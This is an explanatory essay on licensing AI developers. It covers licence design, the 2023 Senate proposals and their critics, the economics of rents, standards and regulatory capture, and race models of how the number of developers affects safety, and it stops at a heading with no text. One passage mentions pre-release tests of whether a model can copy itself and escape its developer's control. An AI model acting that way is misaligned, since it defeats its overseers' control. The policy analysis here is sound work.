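# How Licensing AI Developers Affects Safety Investment and Market Entry

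## What an AI licence is and why its effects are disputed

An AI licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it trains, releases or sells certain AI systems. The authority can refuse or revoke the licence, and a developer that goes ahead without one breaks the law. Governments already license drug makers, airlines, banks and nuclear plants. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and the heads of several AI companies have argued over whether governments should also license AI developers, especially those building the most capable general-purpose models.

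The dispute is partly technical, about whether anyone can test a model well enough to call it safe, and partly economic, about how firms behave once the law makes a market harder to enter. Supporters expect a licence to protect careful developers from rivals who save time and money by skipping safety work, while critics expect it to impose costs on newcomers that only established companies can afford.

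### What separates a licence from other rules

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licensing regime as one that authorises an activity the law otherwise prohibits. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a vaccine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The manufacturer submits data on the vaccine, the production process and the clinical studies, which the agency reviews, and the agency may also inspect the factory.

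Other instruments ask less of a developer, or ask it at a different time.

| Instrument | What the developer has to do | Can the authority stop the activity in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply, meet the conditions, wait for approval | Yes |
| Registration | File information about itself or its model | No |
| Disclosure duty | Publish or hand over information, such as test results | No |
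| Audit | Let an outside examiner check its models or practices | Only where a licence depends on the result |
| Liability | Pay for harm once a court or regulator holds it responsible | No |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may offer a model for testing | No |

Licensing and registration are not always distinct in practice. US law speaks of pesticide "registration", but Guha and colleagues point out that the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a pesticide's costs and benefits before approving it, which makes the registration effectively a licence. The distinguishing feature of a licence is the regulator's power to refuse it. Liability includes no such power, which is why some people find it too weak for AI. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to a fear that some harms would be too severe to leave to rules that apply only afterwards.

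Voluntary testing can gradually become de facto licensing, in which firms wait for government approval although no law requires it. In June 2026, a US executive order set up a framework under which developers may share models with federal evaluators. According to the Hoover Institution, the order rules out any reading of it as mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer might still hold back a finished model until the evaluators are satisfied, for fear of losing its government contracts.

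### Licensing the firm, the training run or the release

An authority can license the developer as a company, a particular training run, or the release of the finished model, and this choice largely determines who bears the cost.

Most proposals concern licences to release a model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compare such a licence to drug regulation, where a company may sell a medicine only after proper testing. They doubt that it would be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and a developer can use a model internally, or sell its output, without releasing it widely. A licence for the training run could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training starts.

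*Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal, models both stages on aircraft certification. A developer planning a training run above some large amount of computation first applies for authorisation, submitting details of the model, forecasts of its capabilities, a timetable and agreed security measures. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results. Approval comes with conditions of use and duties that continue after release. Smith would also license data centres. Microsoft would need a licence for the computing sites it rents to OpenAI, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it.

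Licences for firms differ most in how they affect newcomers. A licence that every firm needs from its first day of business, as a bank does, can keep start-ups out. According to Guha and colleagues, a bill that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in 2023 would require an operating licence only of "dominant" platforms, which the bill defines by monthly users and annual sales. Such a licence cannot keep a start-up out, though it might discourage one from growing past those thresholds.

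Whatever the authority licenses, it needs a standard, and one is hard to set for general-purpose models. Engineers can design a crash test because they know what cars do in crashes. Guha and colleagues observe that a model that can draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions has no single use, and that developers update it often, so the regulator must also decide which changes need fresh approval. If the standard is a poor measure of the real danger, firms will spend money meeting it without making anyone much safer.

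### The vocabulary of the dispute

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff that a developer uses, and the delays it accepts, to make a system less likely to cause harm. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company had waited more than six months between finishing the training of GPT-4 and releasing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Compliance spending is what a firm spends to satisfy a rule, whether or not the system becomes safer, such as the salary of a lawyer who fills in the licence application. A compulsory test counts as both if it uncovers a fault that the developer then repairs.

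An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, such as OpenAI or Google, and an entrant is one trying to join it, such as a start-up raising money for its first model. An entry barrier is a cost or rule that entrants must overcome and that incumbents either do not face or bear more easily. A hypothetical licence costing $5 million a year in tests, staff and fees would equal 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion, and 50% for one with revenue of $10 million.

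Barriers to entry can limit competition and let firms earn rent, which is profit above the normal return. If a town allows only one pharmacy, for example, its owner earns rent. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public, as when an agency lets the largest companies write a test that suits their own products.

A licence can also apply to one part of the AI industry and not another. Frontier training means training general-purpose models at or near the highest capability, such as GPT-4 in 2023, and it takes very large amounts of computation. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. A rule with a high threshold would cover a company training a frontier model but not a university laboratory. A downstream firm adapts a model that someone else trained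 or builds products on it, such as a company that turns OpenAI's model into an assistant for lawyers. An open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A race model is a mathematical model in which developers benefit from finishing first but reduce safety by hurrying. In the simplest kind, each of two laboratories can skip a month of testing to finish a month sooner. An independent assessor is an outside organisation that tests AI models or audits developers for a regulator or under its rules, such as a company that checks whether a chatbot will help a user make a pathogen.

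### The proposals of 2023 and the first objections

The hearing at which Altman described the GPT-4 delay, on 16 May 2023, also started the public dispute. Altman asked Congress to set up an agency that would license every project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He meant the licence for more powerful future systems and said existing models did not need it. Senator Graham said a company has a reason to do things right if an agency can put it out of business.

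Speakers at the same hearing raised the objections. Altman himself warned against a burden that a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not, and he wanted to leave room for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who favoured a safety review before wide release, feared rules that would only "keep out the little players". Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they supervise, and preferred to let injured people sue. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

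In Tech Policy Press' record, Senator Cory Booker asked Altman about concentration. Altman saw a danger in it but also a benefit, because an authority would have fewer frontier firms to watch. This argument for having few firms does not depend on their profits, and it could hold even if firms protected from competition spent no more on safety than before.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave licensing a fuller and more guarded defence. Their paper has 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It lists three regulatory tools in order of severity: voluntary certification, a regulator that punishes violations, and licensing. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seem inadequate, and they thought that requiring licences for the systems of the time might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They acknowledged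 that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations and a waiting period before former officials may work for companies they had regulated. They did not estimate how much these measures would help.

Jeremy Howard answered the proposal the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Under a development licence, a newcomer needs a board's permission to build anything as good as the best existing model. Howard expected this to entrench existing companies and make AI less safe, since a concentrated industry has a single point of failure and a larger profit motive to take risks. He noted that many of the paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Those connections are a fair reason to read the proposal closely, but they don't show whether its prediction is wrong.

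The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan first objected that licensing would be hard to enforce. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, also from 2023, they argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement and that falling costs would soon create too many developers to police. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so licensing would delay the problem by a few years at most. The cost of training the newest models, however, has risen. *Certified Safe* puts the largest training investment at about $600,000 in 2017 and above $100 million in 2024. A licensing threshold that rises with the most advanced models would therefore cover only a handful of rich companies, while one fixed at a given level of capability would reach more and smaller firms every year.

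In September Senator Richard Blumenthal and Senator Hawley published their own framework. An independent body would license developers that maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and it could audit applicants. Hawley was still suspicious of agencies, and the text released by the Office of Senator Blumenthal includes conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture and a right to sue in addition to licensing. The framework is wider in scope than Altman's proposal because it covers both general-purpose models like GPT-4 and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, which a small company can build without working at the frontier.

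Tom Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which administers more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he called a licence an act of exclusion. Spectrum licences, he wrote, had shut out competitors and enriched their holders, who then used their political influence to erode the public duties that came with them. He would keep the standards and the agency from Altman's proposal, apply them to all AI providers, and drop the licence. However, as Wheeler notes, AI models are not scarce like airwaves, so an AI regulator would not have to ration licences and could grant one to every applicant that meets the standard. This difference weakens his warning about quasi-monopoly more than his warning about how licence-holders use their influence.

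### Two chains from the same starting point

The case for protection starts from the incentives developers face without a licence. *Certified Safe* argues that competition rewards them for skimping on safety because the prize for reaching valuable AI first is so large, and it cites a newspaper report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to hurry its tests before a launch. If one developer tests for three months and its rival tests for one, the rival releases first and takes the customers, and the careful developer learns to test less. A licence that required three months of testing from everyone would force the rival to meet the condition or stay out of the market, so the careful developer would keep its customers and its margin. It would then spend more on safety, partly because it could afford to and partly because it would not want to lose a profitable licence.

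The last step of the protection argument is the weakest. A licence can force developers to do a minimum of safety work whether or not they earn extra profit. The argument depends on sheltered firms doing more than that minimum, but they might equally pay the extra profit to shareholders or spend it on a larger training run.

Licensing can entrench incumbents because applications, tests, security and months of waiting cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a November 2023 policy brief, warns that at worst a licensing scheme burdens less-resourced actors, impedes safety research and leaves the market to a few well-resourced companies. Some entrants give up, and others become downstream firms that build on an incumbent's model. With fewer competitors, incumbents lose fewer customers when their products are mediocre, so they have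 less reason to improve them, including their safety. Kapoor and Narayanan add that when thousands of applications run on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, even if each incumbent is careful.

This argument also has a doubtful step. Competition pushes firms to improve what customers notice and will pay for. A business customer may well leave a supplier whose model leaks its data, but it has little reason to leave because the model could help a stranger make a weapon. For harms of that kind, the competitive pressure that incumbents escape under a licence may never have been strong. The Stanford brief raises many of the same concerns about registration, disclosure and auditing as it does about licensing, so a critic who would replace the licence with one of these still has to show that it costs entrants less.

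Both chains assume that a licence reduces entry, but they differ on what the protected firms do next. That assumption is weakest for frontier training, where the price of computation already keeps most firms out. Altman told the senators that few companies would ever train such models because of the resources required. If the licence adds little to that price, it deters few entrants and protects nobody, so neither chain starts. But the same paperwork could prevent a small company that makes facial-recognition software from opening.

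A fall in the number of new firms would fit the protection and entrenchment accounts equally well. Evidence would support the protection account if incumbents raised their safety investment beyond what the licence requires, most of all where the licence had raised margins most, and cut it again when new rivals arrived. It would support the entrenchment account if careful entrants withdrew along with careless ones, while incumbents' profits grew and their extra spending went on compliance without reducing accidents or dangerous faults.

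## Economic theory of licences, profits and quality

Economists modelled versions of both chains for banks, doctors and manufacturers long before anyone proposed licensing AI. They treat safety as one kind of quality, meaning a feature that costs money to provide and that customers usually cannot check before buying. Some models explain why a firm with more profit to lose might behave better, and others explain why an established firm might welcome a demanding rule.

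### Profit as a bond

The protection argument depends on a sheltered firm having a reason to spend its extra profit on safety instead of paying it to shareholders. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, offer one. They imagine a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers care only about wealth. Customers cannot judge a product's quality until they have used it, but if a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out and stop buying from it.

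Once competition has pushed the price down to cost, firms have no financial reason to stay honest, even if every customer hears about cheating. An honest firm earns nothing above the normal return, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, while a firm that sells poor goods at the price of good ones makes a quick gain. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot verify, so the good product disappears. A price above cost gives the firm future profits to lose, and it stays honest as long as their present value exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. If customers buy once a year and the interest rate is 5%, cheating for a year pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the annual profit from honest trade.

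Such profits attract new firms, but the newcomers cannot undercut the old ones, because customers take a lower price as a sign of poor quality. Instead, all the firms spend money on things they could not resell, such as advertising or an ornate shop sign, until the profit only just covers the spending. A firm that cheated would lose this money too, so it serves as collateral. The model therefore does not by itself justify limiting entry. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, object that the model does not explain why firms would use up their profits this way, and that it works only if customers know production costs.

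Kranton (2003) argues in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* that firms competing for market share can eliminate the price premium that would have kept quality high, and that an industry association with the power to limit entry may restore it. Klein and Leffler suggest in a footnote that a government may also need such a premium to enforce its quality rules, and could create one by restricting entry, setting minimum prices or demanding a deposit that firms lose if they break the rules.

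In Klein and Leffler's model, customers who receive poor quality punish the seller by no longer buying from it. When the harm falls on third parties, customers have little reason to leave, so an authority has to punish the seller instead, by taking away its licence.

The nearest model of that arrangement comes from banking. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, describe a bank that chooses in each period between a prudent investment and a gamble. The gamble has a lower average return but pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, depositors or their insurer bear the loss and the regulator closes the bank. The bank stays prudent when

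gain from gambling now ≤ probability that the gamble fails × present value of the bank's future profits.

A bank's charter value, or franchise value, is the value of the future profits it would lose if it failed. If gambling would add $20 million to this year's expected profit but has a one in ten chance of making the bank fail, the charter must be worth at least $200 million to deter it. Competition for deposits raises the interest that banks pay and shrinks their margins, which lowers charter value until gambling becomes attractive.

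This agrees with the protection argument about profits but gives only weak support for limiting entry. Having fewer banks makes each charter worth more, but any bank can still offer depositors a slightly higher rate, take its rivals' customers and gamble with the larger pool of money. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that entry limits cannot produce an efficient outcome while banks remain free to outbid each other. They propose combining a cap on deposit rates with a capital requirement, and also suggest limiting how fast a bank may grow. Similarly, three licensed AI developers could still compete for customers by cutting prices and releasing early, and each would be as tempted as before to save money on tests.

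In the banking model, a rule that forces a bank to put more of its own money at risk gives it more to lose today. But that money is costly to raise, so the rule also lowers future profits and the value of the charter. For banks that look far enough ahead, this second effect is larger, and the rule makes gambling more attractive. Costly conditions on an AI licence would reduce the licence's value in the same way.

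### What the threat of revocation is worth

A simple calculation shows how much safety a licence could buy. The figures are an illustration and not an estimate for any real company.

A licence brings a firm a rent of R dollars a year after it has paid for its safety work. The firm discounts the future at a rate r. If it neglects safety for a year, the authority catches it and revokes the licence with probability q. A permanent income of R a year is worth R/r today, so a year of neglect costs the firm qR/r on average, and the firm will spend up to about that much a year on safety.

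With R at $100 million and r at 10%, the licence is worth $1 billion.

| Chance that neglect costs the firm its licence (q) | Most it will spend on safety a year | The same, if the $100 million is the rent before safety costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $33 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $9 million |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |

The limits in the last column are lower because safety spending in that case reduces the profit that the firm is trying to protect, which changes the formula to qR/(q + r). In both versions, if the authority never revokes a licence, the firm keeps the rent and has no incentive from it to spend on safety.

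These limits are maximums, and a firm that faces a fixed checklist will spend only what the checklist requires, however large its rent. It will spend more only if further safety work keeps lowering its chance of losing the licence, for example because the authority revokes licences after accidents. If another $10 million a year would cut that chance from 3% to 1.5%, a firm with a licence worth $1 billion would spend the money to avoid an expected loss of $15 million, while a firm with a licence worth $500 million would not, because it would avoid a loss of only $7.5 million. The protection argument is strongest in this case, because the larger rent leads the firm to spend on safety beyond the legal minimum.

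The firm must also expect the rent to last. Klein and Leffler show that the bond fails if the final period is known. In its last year of business a firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers foresee this and will not pay for quality in that year, so the firm has no reason to protect its reputation the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The bond can still work if the end date is uncertain, but a short horizon weakens it. If the firm in the example expects a 30% chance each year that a rival's technology will eliminate its rent, its licence is worth $250 million instead of $1 billion. A 5% chance of revocation then justifies only $12.5 million of safety spending. A developer whose best model goes out of date within months may well value its licence this way, and so may one that expects a single breakthrough to decide the competition.

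A frontier developer may, however, expect large profits without any licence if the price of computation shields it from competition. It would lose those profits if an authority closed it down, so the power to revoke a licence gives the authority leverage even if it licenses every applicant that meets the standard. A downstream firm in a crowded market earns little more than the normal return, so it would lose little from revocation unless the law also kept rivals out. A revocable licence could thus improve safety at the frontier with less damage to competition than elsewhere, provided that the authority is willing to revoke it.

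### Whether the authority would revoke

Hellmann and colleagues assume that the regulator inspects every bank at the end of each period and closes any that cannot repay its depositors. They acknowledge that governments often bail banks out in a crisis instead, whether or not the country has formal deposit insurance. An AI authority would face the same temptation, especially if only two or three licensees remained and the state depended on them.

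The probability q is the chance that the authority detects neglect multiplied by the chance that it then revokes the licence. If it detects neglect one time in five and revokes the licence in a quarter of those cases, q is 5%. Suppose the industry shrinks to two developers, and hospitals, tax offices and the armed forces depend on their models. Revoking one licence would then interrupt public services and give the other developer a monopoly. If the authority therefore revokes the licence in only one detected case in twenty, q falls to 1% and the limit on safety spending falls from $50 million to $10 million. The rent would have to rise fivefold, to $500 million a year, to restore the original limit.

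Concentration could also make detection easier, which was Altman's argument for having few frontier firms. If the authority caught neglect twice as often because it had only two firms to watch, q would return to 2% and the limit to $20 million. We cannot tell from theory which of these effects is largest, but experience with occupational boards is discouraging. According to Econlib, licensing agencies usually pursue people who practise without a licence more zealously than they discipline licence-holders.

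Smaller penalties may deter neglect of safety better because an authority is more willing to impose them. For example, it could refuse to license one release and leave the company in business. If a refusal would cost the developer $300 million and neglect leads to one with a probability of 20%, the expected loss is $60 million, compared with $50 million for a 5% chance of losing a licence worth $1 billion. This favours licensing each release rather than the firm, at least where the state cannot do without the firm. A large fine or a forfeitable deposit could have a similar effect even if the licence earned the developer no rent, although an entrant would find it harder than an incumbent to raise the deposit.

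These penalties work only if the authority can recognise neglect. If it can count a developer's tests but cannot judge whether they would reveal a dangerous capability, a firm risks its licence by running too few tests but not by running useless ones. The rent then encourages the firm to run many tests, useful or not. In the example, q may be high for missing paperwork and close to zero for a fault that nobody outside the company could find, so the firm will direct its spending towards the paperwork.

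The worst accidents pose a different problem, because a firm cannot lose more than it has. Hellmann and colleagues put losses in the American savings and loan crisis at $180 billion, or 3.2% of GDP, and cite World Bank figures of up to 40% of GDP for the public cost of banking crises elsewhere. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It is worth $100 million a year to society, but only $1 million a year to a firm whose only stake is a $1 billion licence, so the firm will not take it even if the authority is certain to revoke the licence after a disaster. The licence would have to be worth $30 billion for the firm to take the precaution voluntarily. For harms on this scale, the authority therefore has to specify the precaution and check that it is in place before an accident happens.

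### Minimum standards without extra profit

A licence's minimum standard can raise quality even if licence holders earn no economic rent. In the classic model, from Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad. If half the sellers do work worth $100 and half do work worth $40, buyers will offer about $70. A good seller whose costs are $80 leaves the market, and average quality falls. Leland shows that quality generally deteriorates this way in such markets, and that a minimum standard improves welfare in some cases by removing the worst sellers.

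The benefit is greater where quality is cheap to provide, according to Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the model. Leland conceded that certification would probably be better than licensing. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that such markets tend to deteriorate. But when he assumed that suppliers' opportunity costs decrease, he no longer found that quality is generally too low or that licensing is always desirable.

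Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, treats a licence as a compulsory investment, such as years of medical training, rather than a test of the final service. A well-trained doctor can do good work with less effort and so has less to gain from doing poor work. The equivalent for AI developers would be a requirement to employ a capable testing team or build secure computing facilities. Shapiro finds that licensing tends to help customers who value quality highly and harm those who would have preferred a cheaper service. It may raise total welfare if customers cannot observe the investment. If customers can observe it, licensing makes some people worse off and nobody better off, because those who wanted a trained professional could already have chosen one.

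That result would count heavily against licensing if customers bore all the harm from unsafe AI, because they could read a certificate and decide for themselves. But a certificate does little to protect other people, since a customer may knowingly choose a cheaper and more dangerous AI system. In Shapiro's model, certification may also lead professionals to overinvest in training just to impress customers.

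A standard can also raise the price enough that some customers leave the licensed market. *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, an encyclopedia survey, calls the effect on the quality people actually consume ambiguous. Someone who cannot afford a licensed electrician may do their own wiring. Similarly, customers priced out of licensed AI models may download an unlicensed open-weight one.

All these models leave open how the best firms respond when a standard forces the worst to improve. Ronnen (1991) addresses this in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, where firms choose a quality level, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. They prefer to offer different levels of quality because price competition is fiercer between similar products. A minimum standard forces the low-quality seller to improve. The high-quality seller already meets the standard,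 but it raises its quality too, to keep its product different from its rival's. It cannot restore the whole gap, so price competition intensifies and prices fall relative to quality.

For AI, this would mean that a rule aimed at careless developers also made careful ones safer. It would do so through sharper competition, whereas the protection argument relies on larger rents. According to Ronnen's abstract, benefits to third parties strengthen the argument for a standard in cases such as safety products. But the mechanism works only if the low-quality firm stays in the market and improves. If the standard drives it out, the remaining firm no longer has a rival to distinguish itself from by raising quality.

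The result also depends on how firms compete. *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Valletti, 2000) models firms that choose quantities instead of prices, for example by building capacity and then selling all it produces. A mild standard then always reduces total welfare. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) adds a third firm and finds that average quality rises, contrary to earlier findings for price competition. Frontier developers compete partly on price and partly by building data centres, so neither kind of model clearly fits them. Both kinds also assume that customers care about the quality in question, and a developer cannot set itself apart from its rival by improving a kind of safety that customers ignore.

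### Who sets the standard, and whom it shuts out

In Leland's model, a profession or industry that writes its own standard is also likely to set it too high, because having fewer qualified sellers raises prices for those who remain. Critics of licensing can use this result. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, find that firms have more reason to form a self-regulating body when they are few and can monitor each other cheaply. Frontier developers meet at least the first condition. But Leland's "too high" refers to the interests of buyers and sellers. A standard that is too high for them may still be reasonable, or even too low, when the danger falls on everyone else.

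Stigler (1971) generalised this suspicion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. It prefers this to a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, accepted import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, though they would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with entrants. An industry can obtain such policies because each member gains a lot, while each voter loses too little to find out about the policy and fight it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article has become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used that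 phrase in it.

Stigler's statistical support was thin. He tested whether American states licensed each of eleven occupations earlier where it was larger and more urban. Every statistically significant result had the sign he expected, but more than half of the results were not significant, and he called the findings "not robust". He also recognised limits on what an industry can win. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, the smallest refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8%. Another is resistance from customers who are few and organised. Veterinarians obtained licensing later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to oppose it. An AI licence that raised prices would meet similar opposition from the banks, software companies and other downstream firms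 that buy access to frontier models. A licence for those downstream firms might meet less opposition, because their customers are more scattered.

The economist Sam Peltzman later softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms, and gives the testing of new drugs as an example. A licence that made AI safer could therefore also entrench incumbents, and evidence for one effect would not refute the other.

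Incumbents can profit from an expensive rule even if they have not captured the regulator. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, provided that it hurts rivals more. Its example is an industry-wide wage agreement that falls hardest on firms that employ more labour, and it lists product standards and government regulation among the other possible methods. If a testing rule adds $1 per customer to an incumbent's costs and $4 to a small rival's, and the market price rises by $2, the incumbent earns $1 more on each customer it keeps. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), by the same economists, explains that this strategy is more credible than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because it can be profitable even if the rival stays in the market and does not require the large cash reserves that a price war consumes.

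Researchers disagree about how often firms manage this. Coate and Kleit, in another Federal Trade Commission working paper, compared the theory with two well-known cases and found that it fitted the facts of neither. They considered the theory valid but of extremely limited practical use.

A licence differs from the wage agreement because much of its cost is fixed. A fixed cost doesn't lead a rival that stays in the market to charge more, so it helps the incumbent mainly by keeping rivals out. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, extend the theory to such costs and work out the range in which raising them is profitable. The increase must be large enough to deter a rival, but must cost the incumbent less than it gains from the rival's absence. A licence costing a few million dollars would probably deter some developers from building a small product, but nobody from a frontier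 training run.

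## Race models: whether fewer developers means more safety

Even if the cost of a licence deters nobody from frontier training, an authority could limit the number of frontier developers by refusing applications. Altman wanted few of them because they would be easier to watch. Most race models provide another reason, since they predict that each developer sacrifices more safety for speed when it has more rivals.

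### The trade between safety and speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began this line of work. It models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

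Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the same amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The lower safety costs the team something only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. Gain and cost balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each extra team makes the others less likely to win, so they have less to lose from lowering their own safety.

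Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. The effect depends on μ, which measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 56% chance of disaster with two teams and 72% with five. At a μ of 5, the chance is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

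In this model, a licence could lower n by turning some teams away, or it could set a minimum for s. With a minimum of 0.9, the chance of disaster is at most 10% however many teams compete, provided the authority can measure s.

### Whether each new rival makes the race worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with limited resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

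In the model, a firm can also expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an account from the University of Chicago's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

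Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because the extra resources let developers do more safety work alongside their capability work, but it raises the risk if there are more firms than that. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

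This resembles the protection argument for licensing, but firms in the model must spend the extra money on speed or safety and cannot pay it to shareholders. An authority would also have to know whether its industry had more or fewer firms than the critical number, because a subsidy that makes an industry of three firms safer might make an industry of six more dangerous.

A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached a nearly opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In its model, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a product more competitive, but the loosest restrictions in the industry determine everyone's chance of catastrophe. A single developer is the safest, two are the most reckless, and each additional developer after the second reduces recklessness. Additional developers have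 this effect because a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins when there are many rivals, but a firm still loses almost as much in a catastrophe.

Polborn notes that this holds when the prize is relatively small. His equilibrium condition implies that two developers are more reckless than three only if the developer that most values winning still values it less than avoiding catastrophe. In both papers, one developer is safer than two, but their results can differ on whether two are safer than three. An authority licensing frontier training would probably be choosing among numbers that small.

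### The hurdle for a month of delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race numerically. The race starts with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share x of its computing power to devote to research on more capable models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower developer knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage, but it also spends longer there.

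Developer n tries to maximise

U = exp(−(1/N) × ΣH) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

The first factor is the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe. N is the number of developers, H is the danger that one of them accumulates at its chosen research share, and Σ adds H across all of them. The second factor reduces the value of arriving late, where T is the number of months the developer takes and r is its monthly discount rate. The last factor is what the developer owns at the end. The developer keeps a business worth B whoever leads the market, and with probability p it also wins Π, the prize of commercial leadership. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the developer's odds against that rival by e^κ (e ≈ 2.718), so κ measures how much a head start matters.

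Now let a developer consider arriving slightly earlier. V is the accumulated danger that one month's delay removes when every developer delays. Since a single developer's work accounts for one Nth of the total, a month saved costs it only V/N in added danger. It gains r by not waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of the prize, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the developers will own at the end. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

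V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the minimum amount of danger that a month's delay must remove before a racing developer accepts the delay. If one rule delayed all the developers equally, none of them would gain on the others and the industry would take the whole danger into account, so the minimum would be only r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and the prize at three times B. With these values, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 2.5. With three developers, π is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5, and the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. With two, π is 0.6 and the hurdle is 0.5% + 4.5%, or 5%. With four, π is 3/7 and the hurdle is 1% + 9.6%, or about 10.6%.

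| Developers | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power used for capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A fifth developer changes nothing, because four already use all the computing power that safety research leaves them.

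### Limiting numbers or limiting pace

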